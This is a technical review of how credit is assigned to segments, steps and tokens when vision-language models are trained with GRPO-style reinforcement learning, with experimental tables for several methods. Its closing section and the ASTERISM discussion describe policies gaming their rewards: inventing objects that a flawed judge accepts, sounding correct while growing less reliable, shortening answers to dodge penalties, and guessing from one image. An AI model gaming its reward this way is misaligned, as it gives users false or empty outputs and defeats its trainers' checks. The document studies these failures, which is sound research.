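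Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which each check applies to a known stretch of text. Their method, SD-GRPO, scores each segment against its own reference text. It then assigns credit by comparing the segment only with its counterparts in the other responses, as in the earlier toaster example. The method needs no extra samples or models, and with only one segment it is ordinary GRPO.

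The first task puts three, five or seven photographs side by side in one image. The policy writes three sentences about each, and the training program inserts the numbers that separate the descriptions, so the boundaries between them are always known. The reward for a description is its BERTScore against the start of a human-written one. In the whole-response version, GRPO uses the average of these scores, so both versions score the descriptions the same way and differ only in how they assign credit. The table gives BERTScore multiplied by 100 and averaged over three training runs.

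| Qwen3-VL model | Photographs | Untrained | One averaged reward | Separate rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3 | 26.1 | 37.0 | 38.3 | +1.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | 5 | 22.6 | 35.4 | 36.8 | +1.4 |
| 2 billion parameters | 7 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 35.7 | +2.5 |
| 4 billion parameters | 3 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 billion parameters | 5 | 21.9 | 34.1 | 35.3 | +1.2 |
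| 4 billion parameters | 7 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 35.1 | +2.8 |

Separate rewards do better in every comparison, but the averaged reward achieves 80% to 91% of the improvement. With the smaller model, the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. With the larger model, this is clear only with seven photographs. With three, the standard deviation between runs of each version was 1.2 points, nearly as much as the difference between the versions.

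The theory of misplaced credit predicts the larger gap at seven photographs, because each description's score is then a smaller part of the average. But each photograph appears only once in training, so training with seven photographs per image also takes only 172 steps, compared with 402 with three. If separate rewards mainly speed up learning, stopping earlier would also widen the gap. Longer runs would show whether the averaged reward eventually performs as well.

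Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantage of separate rewards was larger, at 1.7 to 4.3 points, but all the trained models scored lower than with ordinary GRPO. The KL penalty may account for part of this larger advantage. When seven independent scores are averaged, the typical difference in reward between responses is about 38% of what it is for a single score. Dividing by the standard deviation would undo this shrinkage. Without that step, the same penalty restrains training more when the scores are averaged.

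BERTScore is both the training reward and the main measure of success here. The comparison is fair because both versions train on it, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions are more truthful. Separate rewards led on all seven other measures of text quality, including CIDEr, in 10 of the 12 settings. Those measures also compare wording with a reference and never use the picture, so they don't show whether the descriptions are more truthful either.

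### Questions about charts

The second task has right and wrong answers. The policy sees two or three charts and answers four questions about them in turn. A short answer earns a point if it matches the reference exactly, and a longer one earns a score for the words it shares with the reference. The whole-response version again averages the four scores. In one mode the policy answers directly, and in the other it first writes up to 64 tokens of reasoning for each question.

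The table gives the percentage of exact matches after training with ordinary GRPO, followed by the difference that separate rewards made with Dr. GRPO.

| Qwen3-VL model | Mode | One averaged reward | Separate rewards | Difference | Difference with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | direct | 29.5 | 29.1 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | direct | 33.3 | 34.1 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
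| 8 billion parameters | direct | 39.1 | 37.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | reasoning | 30.6 | 31.6 | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | reasoning | 35.3 | 37.6 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | reasoning | 39.1 | 41.3 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

Separate rewards help in all six comparisons with reasoning, but without reasoning they help in two and hurt in four. The test has only 272 questions, so a difference of 2.3 points is about six questions. The largest model gained 2.2 points with reasoning, but its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points under both versions, so the gain could easily be chance. The six gains together are more convincing than any one of them, but they are not independent because they all come from the same questions.

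Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to the longer segments, but their theory of misplaced credit doesn't show that length alone would produce it.

Separate rewards also usually made the reasoning longer, for example 36 tokens per question instead of 29 with the smallest model. Longer reasoning could improve accuracy by itself, but it can't explain the two largest gains, both from the model with 4 billion parameters. Separate rewards left that model's reasoning about the same length under ordinary GRPO and made it shorter under Dr. GRPO.

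The kind of answer may matter as much as the reasoning. For the 89 questions whose reference answers have several parts, Kim and colleagues measured word overlap instead of exact matches. Training with separate rewards gave higher scores in 11 of 12 settings, including five of the six without reasoning. An answer with several parts can be partly right, so the sampled responses differ in more ways than right and wrong, and a separate reward has more differences to measure.

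Kim and colleagues also added reasoning to the photograph task, using the 4-billion-parameter model. The advantage of separate rewards grew from 1.5 to 2.9 points with three photographs and from 1.2 to 4.4 with five, but shrank from 2.8 to 1.2 with seven. Both versions described the photographs worse than they had without reasoning.

### When the parts depend on each other

The third task uses real figures from *Nature Communications*, each with two to seven labelled parts. The policy captions every part in one continuous response. The captions depend on one another. For example, the caption for part (b) might refer to "the same sample after 24 hours", which makes sense only if the caption for part (a) has introduced the sample.

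The reward combines two automatic measures of similarity to the published caption. One matches tokens, as BERTScore does, but uses a language model for scientific text. The other is based on the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. Responses with missing or misordered labels get −1.

In the main comparison, the whole-response version scores the joined captions against the joined reference, while SD-GRPO scores each caption separately. The two versions therefore differ in both how they judge captions and how they assign credit. Each scores higher on the measure it was trained on, which is weak evidence for either method.

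This experiment is the most informative of the three because it includes an additional variant, in which Kim and colleagues scored each caption separately, averaged the scores and gave the resulting advantage to every token. This variant differs from the whole-response version only in the judging, and it keeps the same scores as SD-GRPO but changes how the trainer uses them. The results below are for the model with 4 billion parameters, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three runs.

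| Judging | Credit | Score for the joined text | Average score per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| Joined text | same for every token | 41.6 | 39.2 |
| Each caption, then averaged | same for every token | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| Each caption | separate for each caption | 41.2 | 40.4 |
| Both | half separate, half shared | 42.0 | 40.4 |

Finer judging alone left the average score per caption unchanged and lowered the score for the joined text. Keeping the same scores separate then raised both. The improvement in the average per caption over the untrained model rose from 1.0 to 2.2 points, a difference clearly larger than the variation between runs.

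The photograph and chart tasks also keep the judging fixed, but their segments are separate by design. This result shows that separate credit can help in ordinary connected text, and that averaging a fine-grained judge's scores during training can lose the benefit of having one.

SD-GRPO also differs from the averaged version by dividing each caption's scores by their own spread, which gives all captions equal weight. In a plain average, the captions whose scores vary most have the most influence. Kim and colleagues partly credit this normalisation for the gain. They could have tested how much it contributes by normalising each caption's scores, averaging them across captions and giving the result to every token, much as GDPO does with different kinds of reward.

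### Blending the two advantages

The last row of the table comes from mixing the advantage of the segment with that of the whole response:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{blend}}_{g,s} = \alpha\,\hat{A}_{g,s} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_g$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is SD-GRPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is whole-response GRPO. Kim and colleagues used 0.5.

Mixing the two advantages loses some of the benefit of separate credit, as the four captions of the kettle photograph show. In caption A, the false sentence about the toaster had an advantage of −0.58 on its own and +1.41 as part of the whole caption. Its mixed advantage is +0.42, so training would still make the sentence more likely, though less so than with ordinary GRPO. In caption C, the true toaster sentence gets +0.87, half of what it would get with separate credit.

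In return, the shared half gives a caption credit for its effect on the others. The blend scored highest on the joined text with both model sizes and tied with SD-GRPO on the average per caption, although Kim and colleagues describe it as winning on both measures. With 8 billion parameters, the joined text scored 42.7 with the blend, 42.3 with whole-response training and 41.8 with separate rewards.

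The exact proportion is uncertain. In single runs with the smaller model, a weight of 0.75 on the separate part scored 40.8 per caption, compared with 40.4 for equal weights, and the joined text scored the same. The shared half also includes the scores of earlier captions, and Kim and colleagues did not try leaving them out.

These scores also served as rewards, so a check by GPT-4o is useful. GPT-4o graded the captions from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the published ones, without seeing the figures.

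| Qwen3-VL model | Whole response | Separate rewards | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.37 |
| 8 billion parameters | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.45 |

Separate rewards alone bring no improvement here. The blend leads only slightly in the grades, but it also won more direct comparisons than it lost, by 8.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the opponent and the model size. All the grades are low. On GPT-4o's scale, a 2 means several errors or substantial omissions.

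### Captions without fixed parts

SD-GRPO needs a reference text for every segment, and the segments have to correspond across responses. Numbered photographs, questions and labelled subfigures guarantee that correspondence, but an ordinary description of a photograph doesn't. One caption may begin with the kettle, another with the toaster, and a third may cover both in one sentence. Comparing the captions' first sentences would then measure how hard the subjects are to describe as much as how well each caption describes them.

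Kim and colleagues suggest using a language model to divide such responses into segments. The model would also have to match the segments by subject and decide what to do when only one of eight captions mentions the toaster, since there is nothing to compare that sentence with. The same problem arises when a caption invents a cup, because the other captions, if accurate, won't mention one. BALTO's formula avoids the matching by giving wrong tokens a fixed penalty, but it depends on a judge that can find those tokens.

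## Do finer rewards help when the response is a chain of reasoning?

A chain of reasoning is harder to judge in parts than a caption. A judge can check each sentence of a caption against the picture, but each reasoning step depends on the ones before it, and a program can often check only the final answer. Kim and colleagues' chart questions were easier to judge separately because every question in a response had its own reference answer.

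Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 12 kettles and 8 toasters, and the question is how many more kettles than toasters it sold. A model writes:

1. The kettle bar reaches 12.
2. The toaster bar reaches 6.
3. The difference is 12 − 6 = 6.

The answer is wrong, but only the second step contains a mistake, since the subtraction is correct for the numbers the model had. GRPO still gives all three steps the same negative advantage. It can also reinforce mistakes. If a model misreads the bars as 10 and 6, it gets the right answer, 4, and GRPO reinforces both misreadings.

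Misreading the picture is a common cause of wrong answers. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and had a larger model classify the trained model's mistakes on MathVerse. Misreadings made up 48.9% of the mistakes, far more than errors in calculation or in applying rules.

Some researchers respond by collecting new information about the steps, from people or from tests of where each step leads. Others keep the final answer as the only source of reward and change how much of it each token receives. Redistribution takes less work, but it cannot distinguish a correct reading from a wrong one. It multiplies the response's advantage by weights that are never negative, so it never discourages a misreading in a response that reaches the right answer.

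### Labelling a step by where it leads

An outcome reward model gives a solution one score, and a process reward model scores each step. To train a process reward model, researchers need a label for every step.

People can provide these labels. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) hired 13 annotators for three days to mark each step of 2,866 solutions to questions with pictures as correct, incorrect or neutral (containing no reasoning). The annotators saw the right answer. At about $37 per person per day, the 26,950 labels cost roughly $1,400, or 5 cents each. Wang and colleagues used the labels only to test judges.

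For training they needed about 2 million labels, which would have cost around $100,000 at that rate. They generated them automatically instead. InternVL2.5, a family of open vision-language models, wrote four solutions to each question, and the researchers split each solution into at most 12 steps. After every step, a model finished the solution 16 times. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer:

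$$mc_i = \frac{\text{correct continuations after step } i}{\text{sampled continuations after step } i}$$

The chart solution might produce these counts:

| Step | Correct continuations | $mc_i$ | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle bar reaches 12. | 14 of 16 | 0.875 | | correct |
| The toaster bar reaches 6. | 2 of 16 | 0.125 | −0.75 | correct |
| The difference is 12 − 6 = 6. | 0 of 16 | 0 | −0.125 | incorrect |

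In two of the continuations from the second step, the model reread the toaster bar and corrected its error. Wang and colleagues label a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so the misreading is labeled correct and the valid subtraction is labeled incorrect.

The rule is lenient. If each continuation has a 5% chance of recovering from an error, at least one of 16 will succeed 56% of the time. If the continuations' answers are random guesses among four options, a wrong step will pass 99% of the time. The automatic labels mark about 10% of steps as incorrect, while human annotators marked 29%. The two sets contain different questions and solutions, but the lenient rule probably explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues tried requiring more successes, but the resulting reward model was worse.

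The changes in the table point to the misreading much more clearly than the labels do. In the terms used earlier for PPO, $mc_i$ estimates the value function and its change estimates the advantage. But the change is noisier. If a step leaves the chance of success at one half, two sets of 16 continuations will still give different counts 86% of the time, so most such steps would appear to help or hurt.

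Wang and colleagues trained a version on the changes and used it to pick the best of eight answers. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.4%, compared with 41.1% for the version trained on the lenient labels. They also attribute the lower accuracy to noise in the counts.

The counts also depend on which model finishes the solutions, since a stronger model would recover from more mistakes. Zhang therefore treats process reward models' scores as proxies for credit unless researchers calibrate them against continuations or the effects of replacing a step.

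### Step scores for choosing among answers

The trained judge, also called VisualPRM, has 8 billion parameters. It predicts whether each step of a solution is correct, taking the steps in turn, and the average of these predictions is the solution's score. On the human labels it reached an F1 score of 62.0, averaged over correct and incorrect steps. Guessing scores 50.0 and GPT-4o scored 60.3. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0 when prompted to do the same task, because it judged almost every step correct.

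VisualPRM is a modest judge, but using it to pick among eight answers raises InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on the benchmark questions from 32.8% with one attempt to 41.2%.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on nearly identical data, but joined each solution into a single step with one label. When this model chose from eight answers, accuracy was about 39.7%, which was 1.5 points lower. Scoring each solution as a whole therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement.

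With 128 answers, the gap grew to 4.3 points. The outcome model did worse than it had with 64, and about a point worse than taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model. Coste and colleagues found the same decline as the number of candidates grew when they used a single reward model to pick among them.

However, the process reward model had more to learn from. It received five or six labels per solution instead of one, and each label required 16 continuations, or about 90 for every solution in the training set. Those continuations are complete solutions with known answers, so the outcome model could have trained on them too. Because it did not, the gap may reflect the extra sampling as well as the finer labels.

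How the judge combines its step scores also matters. Averaging them gave 41.1%, and using the lowest gave 40.4% in the same test. Using the highest gave 35.9%, because most solutions begin with a step that scores nearly 1 regardless of what follows.

All these experiments use the scores only to choose among finished answers, not to train the policy. *VRPRM* (2025) extends this use with a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring each step.

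### Step rewards during training

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-VL*, use information about steps to train the policy. Their method, StepGRPO, needs no process reward model. GPT-4 reads a reference solution for each question and extracts the key steps, such as "6/3 = 2", along with equivalent ways to write them. A program then counts how many of them appear in the policy's response. If the share is $k$, the accuracy reward is

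$$r_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha k & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha k & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if there is no answer} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. A second reward gives 1 point if the response describes the image, explains its approach, works through the steps and states the answer, in a sensible order.

StepGRPO adds these rewards together and normalises the total within a group of four responses, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. Zhang, Huang and colleagues call the reward dense, but only the way responses are judged is finer-grained than usual.

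Finer rewards can still help when the policy never finds the right answer. Suppose all four responses are wrong but well structured, and contain none, half, all and none of the key steps. An outcome reward would be 0 for each, so the policy would learn nothing. StepGRPO gives rewards of 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.00, which normalisation turns into advantages of −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 and −0.90. The response with all the key steps gets a large positive advantage despite its wrong answer.

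Zhang, Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on worked solutions, then compared rewards on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. Accuracy was 61.7% before reinforcement learning, 62.3% with an outcome reward and 63.5% with StepGRPO. The usual MathVista test set has 1,000 questions, so StepGRPO's lead over the outcome reward is about 12 questions. Their headline gain for this model, 3.8 points averaged over eight benchmarks, is measured from the model before fine-tuning, so it includes the effects of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

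A separate ablation suggests that the key steps contributed little by themselves. The model trained with only the accuracy reward, which combines the outcome with the key steps, scored 62.4%, 0.1 points more than with the outcome reward. Most of the lead appeared when the researchers added the reward for structure, which doesn't check whether any step is true. But these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The fine-tuned model scores 61.2% in the ablation and 61.7% in the other comparison.

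Han and colleagues tested StepGRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the initial fine-tuning. The model averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as its 47.7% before training, while GRPO reached 50.2%. StepGRPO may depend on fine-tuning that teaches the policy the expected structure, but this result does not support the idea that step rewards help more than outcome rewards.

Newer methods try to judge steps by their visual content. *PaLMR* (2026) prepares checkable facts about each picture and adds a perception reward to GRPO's rewards for the answer and format. *RelPRM* (2026) bases process reward models on evidence about relations. Such rewards could catch a misread bar in a chart even when the final answer is right, if the visual checks are reliable.

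### Giving more credit to tokens that depend on the image

In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) report that only a small share of a response's tokens depends strongly on the image. Their method, VPPO, redistributes the final reward by concentrating the update on those tokens, without scoring any steps.

To find these tokens, it processes the same response twice, once with the original image and once with parts of the image randomly masked. Let $x$ be the original input and $x^-$ the masked one. The visual dependency of token $t$ is the divergence between the model's predictions:

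$$d_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x^-, y_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. In "The toaster bar reaches 6", masking the bar should change the prediction at "6" a lot and the prediction at "bar" very little.

VPPO then sets the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ to

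$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = s_i\,m_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for the 40% of tokens with the highest dependency and 0 for the rest. The factor $s_i$ depends on the average dependency of the whole response. VPPO therefore also changes how much different responses count.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues object that reasoning needs more than perception. The subtraction in the chart solution barely depends on the image once the model has written down the two numbers, but it still has to be right. Their method, GCPO (*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, 2026), keeps the image and changes the question instead. It uses a second version of the prompt with an instruction to answer wrongly, and ranks the tokens by how much their predictions change between the two versions. Each token's credit is weighted by its rank, from 0 for the smallest change to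 1 for the largest.

Both methods build on DAPO, a version of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, changes the clipping and skips questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, so it is the right baseline. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two separate studies. The first study used visual reasoning questions from ViRL39K for training, and the second used geometry questions from Geo3K.

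| Training | ViRL39K, five tests | Geo3K, four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 47.7 |
| GRPO | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| DAPO | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| VPPO | 54.7 | 50.3 |
| GCPO | 55.1 | not tested |

In the first study, VPPO beats DAPO by 2 points and leads on all five tests. All these figures except the GCPO result come from Huang, Qu and colleagues' own experiments. DAPO achieves about 90% of VPPO's improvement over the untrained model. Part of that improvement may come from learning the only answer format the tests accept.

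The second column comes from Han and colleagues, who were testing a rival method. In their results, VPPO scores about the same as GRPO and half a point below DAPO. Their training data and tests differ from those of the first study, so the result doesn't refute it, but it suggests the benefit depends on the setting.

GCPO's ablations also raise doubts about why such weights help. On MM12k, a mathematics test, DAPO scored 82.1 without any token weights. Comparing the real image with a blank one also gave 82.1, and VPPO's masking gave 82.8. Replacing the question with the uninformative prompt "Answer the question" gave 82.3, and asking for a wrong answer gave 83.1. These contrasts measure very different things, yet their results are within a point of one another. The first two contrasts come from VPPO's experiments and the last two from GCPO's, so the methods also differ in other ways.

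How the weights were scaled had a much larger effect. With the same tokens and the same contrast, GCPO scored 83.1 with ranks, 81.0 with a softmax and 62.5 when the weights were proportional to the raw divergence within each response's range. A few tokens, often including the first, have extremely high divergence. Proportional weights give them most of the credit, so the model learns little from the rest.

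### Weighting whole paragraphs

Han and colleagues' own method, KAWHI, gives each paragraph of a response a weight based on how closely it relates to the important parts of the picture. It works in four stages:

1. An algorithm groups neighbouring patches of the picture with similar brightness and edges. It keeps the groups with strong edges, such as lines and labels, and only a sample of the background.
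2. The researchers find the attention heads that matter most for vision. Attention heads are the components through which a token draws information from other tokens. They switch off heads one position at a time and keep those whose removal hurts a general vision test most.
3. For each token of the response, KAWHI measures how well its query vector in these heads matches the key vectors of the selected image patches. The average match is the token's score $a_t$.
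4. It averages $a_t$ over each paragraph and turns the averages into weights.

If $\bar{a}_j$ is the average for paragraph $j$ and the response has $M$ paragraphs, the weight is

$$\tilde{w}_j = (1-\lambda)\frac{e^{\bar{a}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{\bar{a}_k/\tau}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}, \qquad w_j = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\,\tilde{w}_j$$

Every token in paragraph $j$ gets the advantage $w_j\hat{A}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best-matching paragraph, and $\lambda$ controls how much equal weighting is mixed in. In one geometry solution, the paragraph that states the given facts and the one that applies the rule that determines the answer got the highest weights. The introduction and the restated answer got lower weights.

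Han and colleagues added KAWHI to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that limits updates according to the probability of the whole response. They tested each combination on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, and the average over four mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points in all six comparisons. With GRPO, scores on five chart tests rose by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The extra computation made each training step about 4% slower.

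The runs with and without KAWHI use the same reward and data, so comparing them tests credit assignment. The next table shows ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with scores averaged over MathVerse and MATH-Vision.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1 |
| KAWHI | 38.4 |
| Random patches instead of selected ones | 37.7 |
| All patches | 37.5 |
| Only the unimportant patches | 36.8 |
| All attention heads | 37.5 |
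| A weight for each sentence | 36.9 |
| A weight for each token | 36.4 |

The order makes sense, since only the unimportant patches do worse than GRPO. But random patches still achieve almost half of the improvement, so careful selection of regions can account for only part of it.

### Tokens that need more than one image

*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses guessing on questions that require several pictures. The policy can sometimes guess the answer from just one, and an outcome reward gives that guess the same score as a correct answer reached by comparing the pictures.

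Cho and colleagues first measured how common this shortcut is. One image or the question alone was enough to answer 24.2% of about 33,000 questions from 19 public benchmarks. Models take the shortcut even when it doesn't work. On questions that need more than one image, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model gave when shown only one image. A wrong option picked at random would match about half the time.

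Their training method, cross-image credit assignment (CICA), looks for tokens that no single picture can explain. Let $x$ be the input with all images and $x^{(k)}$ the input with only image $k$ visible. For each token, CICA compares its probability under all images with its probability under the single image that makes it most likely:

$$\sigma_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_k \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x^{(k)}, y_{<t})$$

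Suppose two photographs show a kitchen counter before and after somebody moved the kettle, and the model writes "The red kettle moved." The word "red" has a probability of 0.9 whether the model sees both photographs or only one, so $\sigma$ is 0. "Moved" has a probability of 0.6 with both photographs, 0.1 with only the first and 0.2 with only the second, so $\sigma = \log(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.10$.

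CICA converts these values into weights around 1:

$$w_t = 1 + \beta s\,u_t, \qquad u_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_t - \bar{h}), \qquad h_t = \tanh\frac{\sigma_t - \bar{\sigma}}{\tau}$$

Bars mark averages, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights change with differences in $\sigma$. The strength $\beta$ is below 1, so no weight can be negative. The switch $s$ is 1 for correct responses with a positive advantage and wrong responses with a negative advantage, and 0 otherwise. If "red" and "moved" were the only two tokens, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.55$, their weights would be 0.70 and 1.30. The average weight stays at 1, so CICA moves credit between tokens without changing the total.

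Besides reducing noise, CICA adds a preference for combining images, which the outcome reward doesn't include. It can do this because its contrast depends on which token the model picks, whereas VPPO's divergence compares complete sets of predictions and is the same whichever token is picked. Suppose a model can continue in two ways that lead to the right answer equally often, one based on a single photograph and one based on both. GRPO doesn't favor either, but if both usually earn above-average rewards, CICA reinforces the second more.

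Cho and colleagues trained three models on about 49,000 questions, each with several images. All methods used the same data, accuracy reward, prompts and number of sampled responses. Their benchmark is also called ASTERISM, and they removed questions from it that can be answered from one image. The table gives scores on this benchmark.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | Best of three other methods for visual inputs | CICA |
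|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.7 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 70.6 |

In most comparisons so far, a single reward achieved most of the improvement. Here GRPO adds at most 1 point, while CICA adds 2.6 to 6.0, probably because the outcome reward for this task also reinforces the shortcut. More samples would make GRPO's updates less noisy but would not remove that incentive.

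The same researchers designed CICA and the benchmark around the same problem, so CICA's lead may be smaller on other tests. With CICA, scores on ten ordinary single-image benchmarks, including POPE, stayed the same or rose.

Ablations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B test the explanation. The last column shows each version's gain over GRPO when all images are visible, minus its gain when only one is. A high value means that training specifically improved the use of several images.

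| Version | ASTERISM score | Extra gain with all images |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.7 | |
| CICA with $\sigma$ shuffled among tokens | 41.3 | −1.0 |
| Weights only on correct responses | 44.1 | +1.5 |
| Comparison with no images | 44.4 | +0.8 |
| Comparison with the average single image | 45.6 | +2.2 |
| Comparison with the best single image (CICA) | 46.7 | +5.0 |

Shuffling the values removes the whole benefit, so the benefit depends on CICA giving the weights to the right tokens. The comparison with no images is close to VPPO's idea, since it finds tokens that depend on any visual input. It keeps about half of the score gain but little of the extra gain, because it also rewards tokens that the model reads from a single image.

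In wrong responses, CICA puts a heavier penalty on tokens that combine images. Removing those weights lowered performance by 2.6 points. This result is less intuitive, because the heavier penalty might seem to discourage the skill CICA is meant to teach. Perhaps errors in wrong responses often occur where the model tries to combine the images, but the ablation doesn't test this.

CICA needs one extra pass per image for each response, which takes up about 9% of a training step for this model. It needs no additional samples or reward model.

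### Tokens or paragraphs?

Han and colleagues argue that tokens and sentences are too small to receive separate credit. A reasoning step often runs over several sentences, and in their view splitting it breaks up its meaning and adds noise to the weights. However, VPPO, GCPO and CICA all work with tokens and report gains.

The most direct evidence for Han and colleagues' position is their ablation, which keeps the same attention scores and changes only the unit. On MathVerse, accuracy was 47.6% with paragraphs, 47.1% with sentences and 46.2% with tokens. On MATH-Vision, it was 29.3% with paragraphs and 26.6% with either smaller unit. These percentages correspond to 89 and 81 correct answers out of 304, the size of the benchmark's small test set, and a difference of eight questions could easily be chance.

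KAWHI's formula also puts small units at a disadvantage. The shares $\tilde{w}_j$ add up to 1, so the average weight is

$$w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{M}$$

With weights between 0.5 and 1.5, the average weight is 0.75 for a response with four paragraphs but only about 0.503 for one with 300 separately weighted tokens. Unless the temperature is low enough to single out a few tokens, all tokens will get nearly the same weight. The token version would then be close to GRPO with smaller updates, and its lower score would be little evidence that tokens are too small a unit. CICA avoids this problem by keeping the average weight at 1, and GCPO's ranks don't depend on the number of tokens.

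GCPO's results with different scaling rules support the same caution. On MM12k, its token weights did better than DAPO when scaled by rank but worse under the other two rules, even though all three rules weighted individual tokens. Han and colleagues' results for VPPO don't isolate the effect of the unit either, because VPPO uses a different score and ignores 60% of the tokens.

Whether larger or smaller units work better depends on the score. If every token in a paragraph is equally relevant but each measurement has independent noise, averaging over 25 tokens reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth. This could help KAWHI, whose attention scores measure relevance indirectly. But if only one of the 25 tokens contains the reading from the picture, as in "The toaster bar reaches 6", averaging also reduces that token's signal to 1/25 and spreads the rest of the credit over words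 that didn't matter. Huang, Qu and colleagues' finding that few tokens depend strongly on the image supports using smaller units.

In BALTO's text-only experiments, rewarding tokens also worked better than rewarding whole claims, but its verifier identified which tokens were wrong. The scores in VPPO, KAWHI and CICA measure relevance, not truth, so tokens may not be the right unit for them.

CICA's shuffling test shows that its token scores contain useful information, but not that tokens are the best unit. Shuffling also destroys the differences between paragraphs, so a version that averaged $\sigma$ over each paragraph might work as well or better. Cho and colleagues could test this by adding this averaging step and keeping the average weight at 1.

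## Can finer rewards be wrong or gamed?

A finer reward gives a judge's scores more influence over individual words, and those scores can be wrong. Even with an error-free judge, the policy can learn undesirable behavior, because it controls how many claims it makes and what it leaves out.

### When the judge gets one claim wrong

If a judge accepts any mention of a fork next to a plate, even when the image shows no fork, the policy learns to invent forks. Scoring each sentence separately strengthens this effect. In a description of ten independent sentences, separate scores push the policy towards mentioning the fork about three times as strongly as one score for the whole response does. They strengthen the push towards true statements by the same factor.

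Token-level credit applies rewards and penalties to even smaller parts of a response. If the judge in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* wrongly marks "red" as an error in a correct sentence about the kettle, the penalty falls only on "red".

Rewarding reasoning steps carries the same risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a process reward model that favours plausible-looking steps can teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

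### Saying less and saying more

Now suppose the judge is always right, and a model is selecting which of five claims about the kettle photograph to include. The table gives the model's estimate of the probability that each claim is true and the expected reward for including it.

| Claim | Probability | −1 if false | +1 if true | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a kettle | 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 | +0.98 |
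| There is a toaster | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.95 | +0.90 |
| The kettle is red | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| The toaster is to its right | 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| There is a cup | 0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| All five | | −1.26 | +3.74 | +2.48 |

With penalties alone, every claim lowers the expected reward, even the one about the kettle, so the best caption is an empty one. With bonuses alone, every claim raises the expected reward, including one about a cup that is probably not there. With both, the model gets the highest expected reward, 3.08, by making the first four claims and leaving out the cup.

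If a true claim earns $b$ and a false one loses $c$, a claim with probability $p$ is worth making when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The ratio of the penalty to the bonus therefore determines how sure the model must be before including a detail. If the penalty is four times the bonus, the threshold is 0.8, and the model should also leave out the toaster's position.

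Averaging still rewards saying less, because the expected share of true claims rises from 0.75 for all five claims to 0.89 for the first four and 0.99 for the kettle alone. PPO's value function doesn't remove this incentive either. If it correctly predicts 1.26 points of penalties and the policy happens to stop immediately, stopping gets an advantage of +1.26.

ESREAL's policy learned to write as little as possible when trained on token penalties alone. FGAIF also uses only penalties, but its responses stayed about as long as LLaVA-RLHF's, perhaps because the KL penalty kept the policy near its starting model.

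A reward formula can also penalize extra steps without appearing to. One step reward in the textbook is $r_t = \log q$, where $q$ is the judged probability that the step is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so three steps with $q = 0.9$ have a total reward of $-0.32$, and ten have $-1.05$. Unless another term offsets this, the policy gets a higher total reward by skipping steps.

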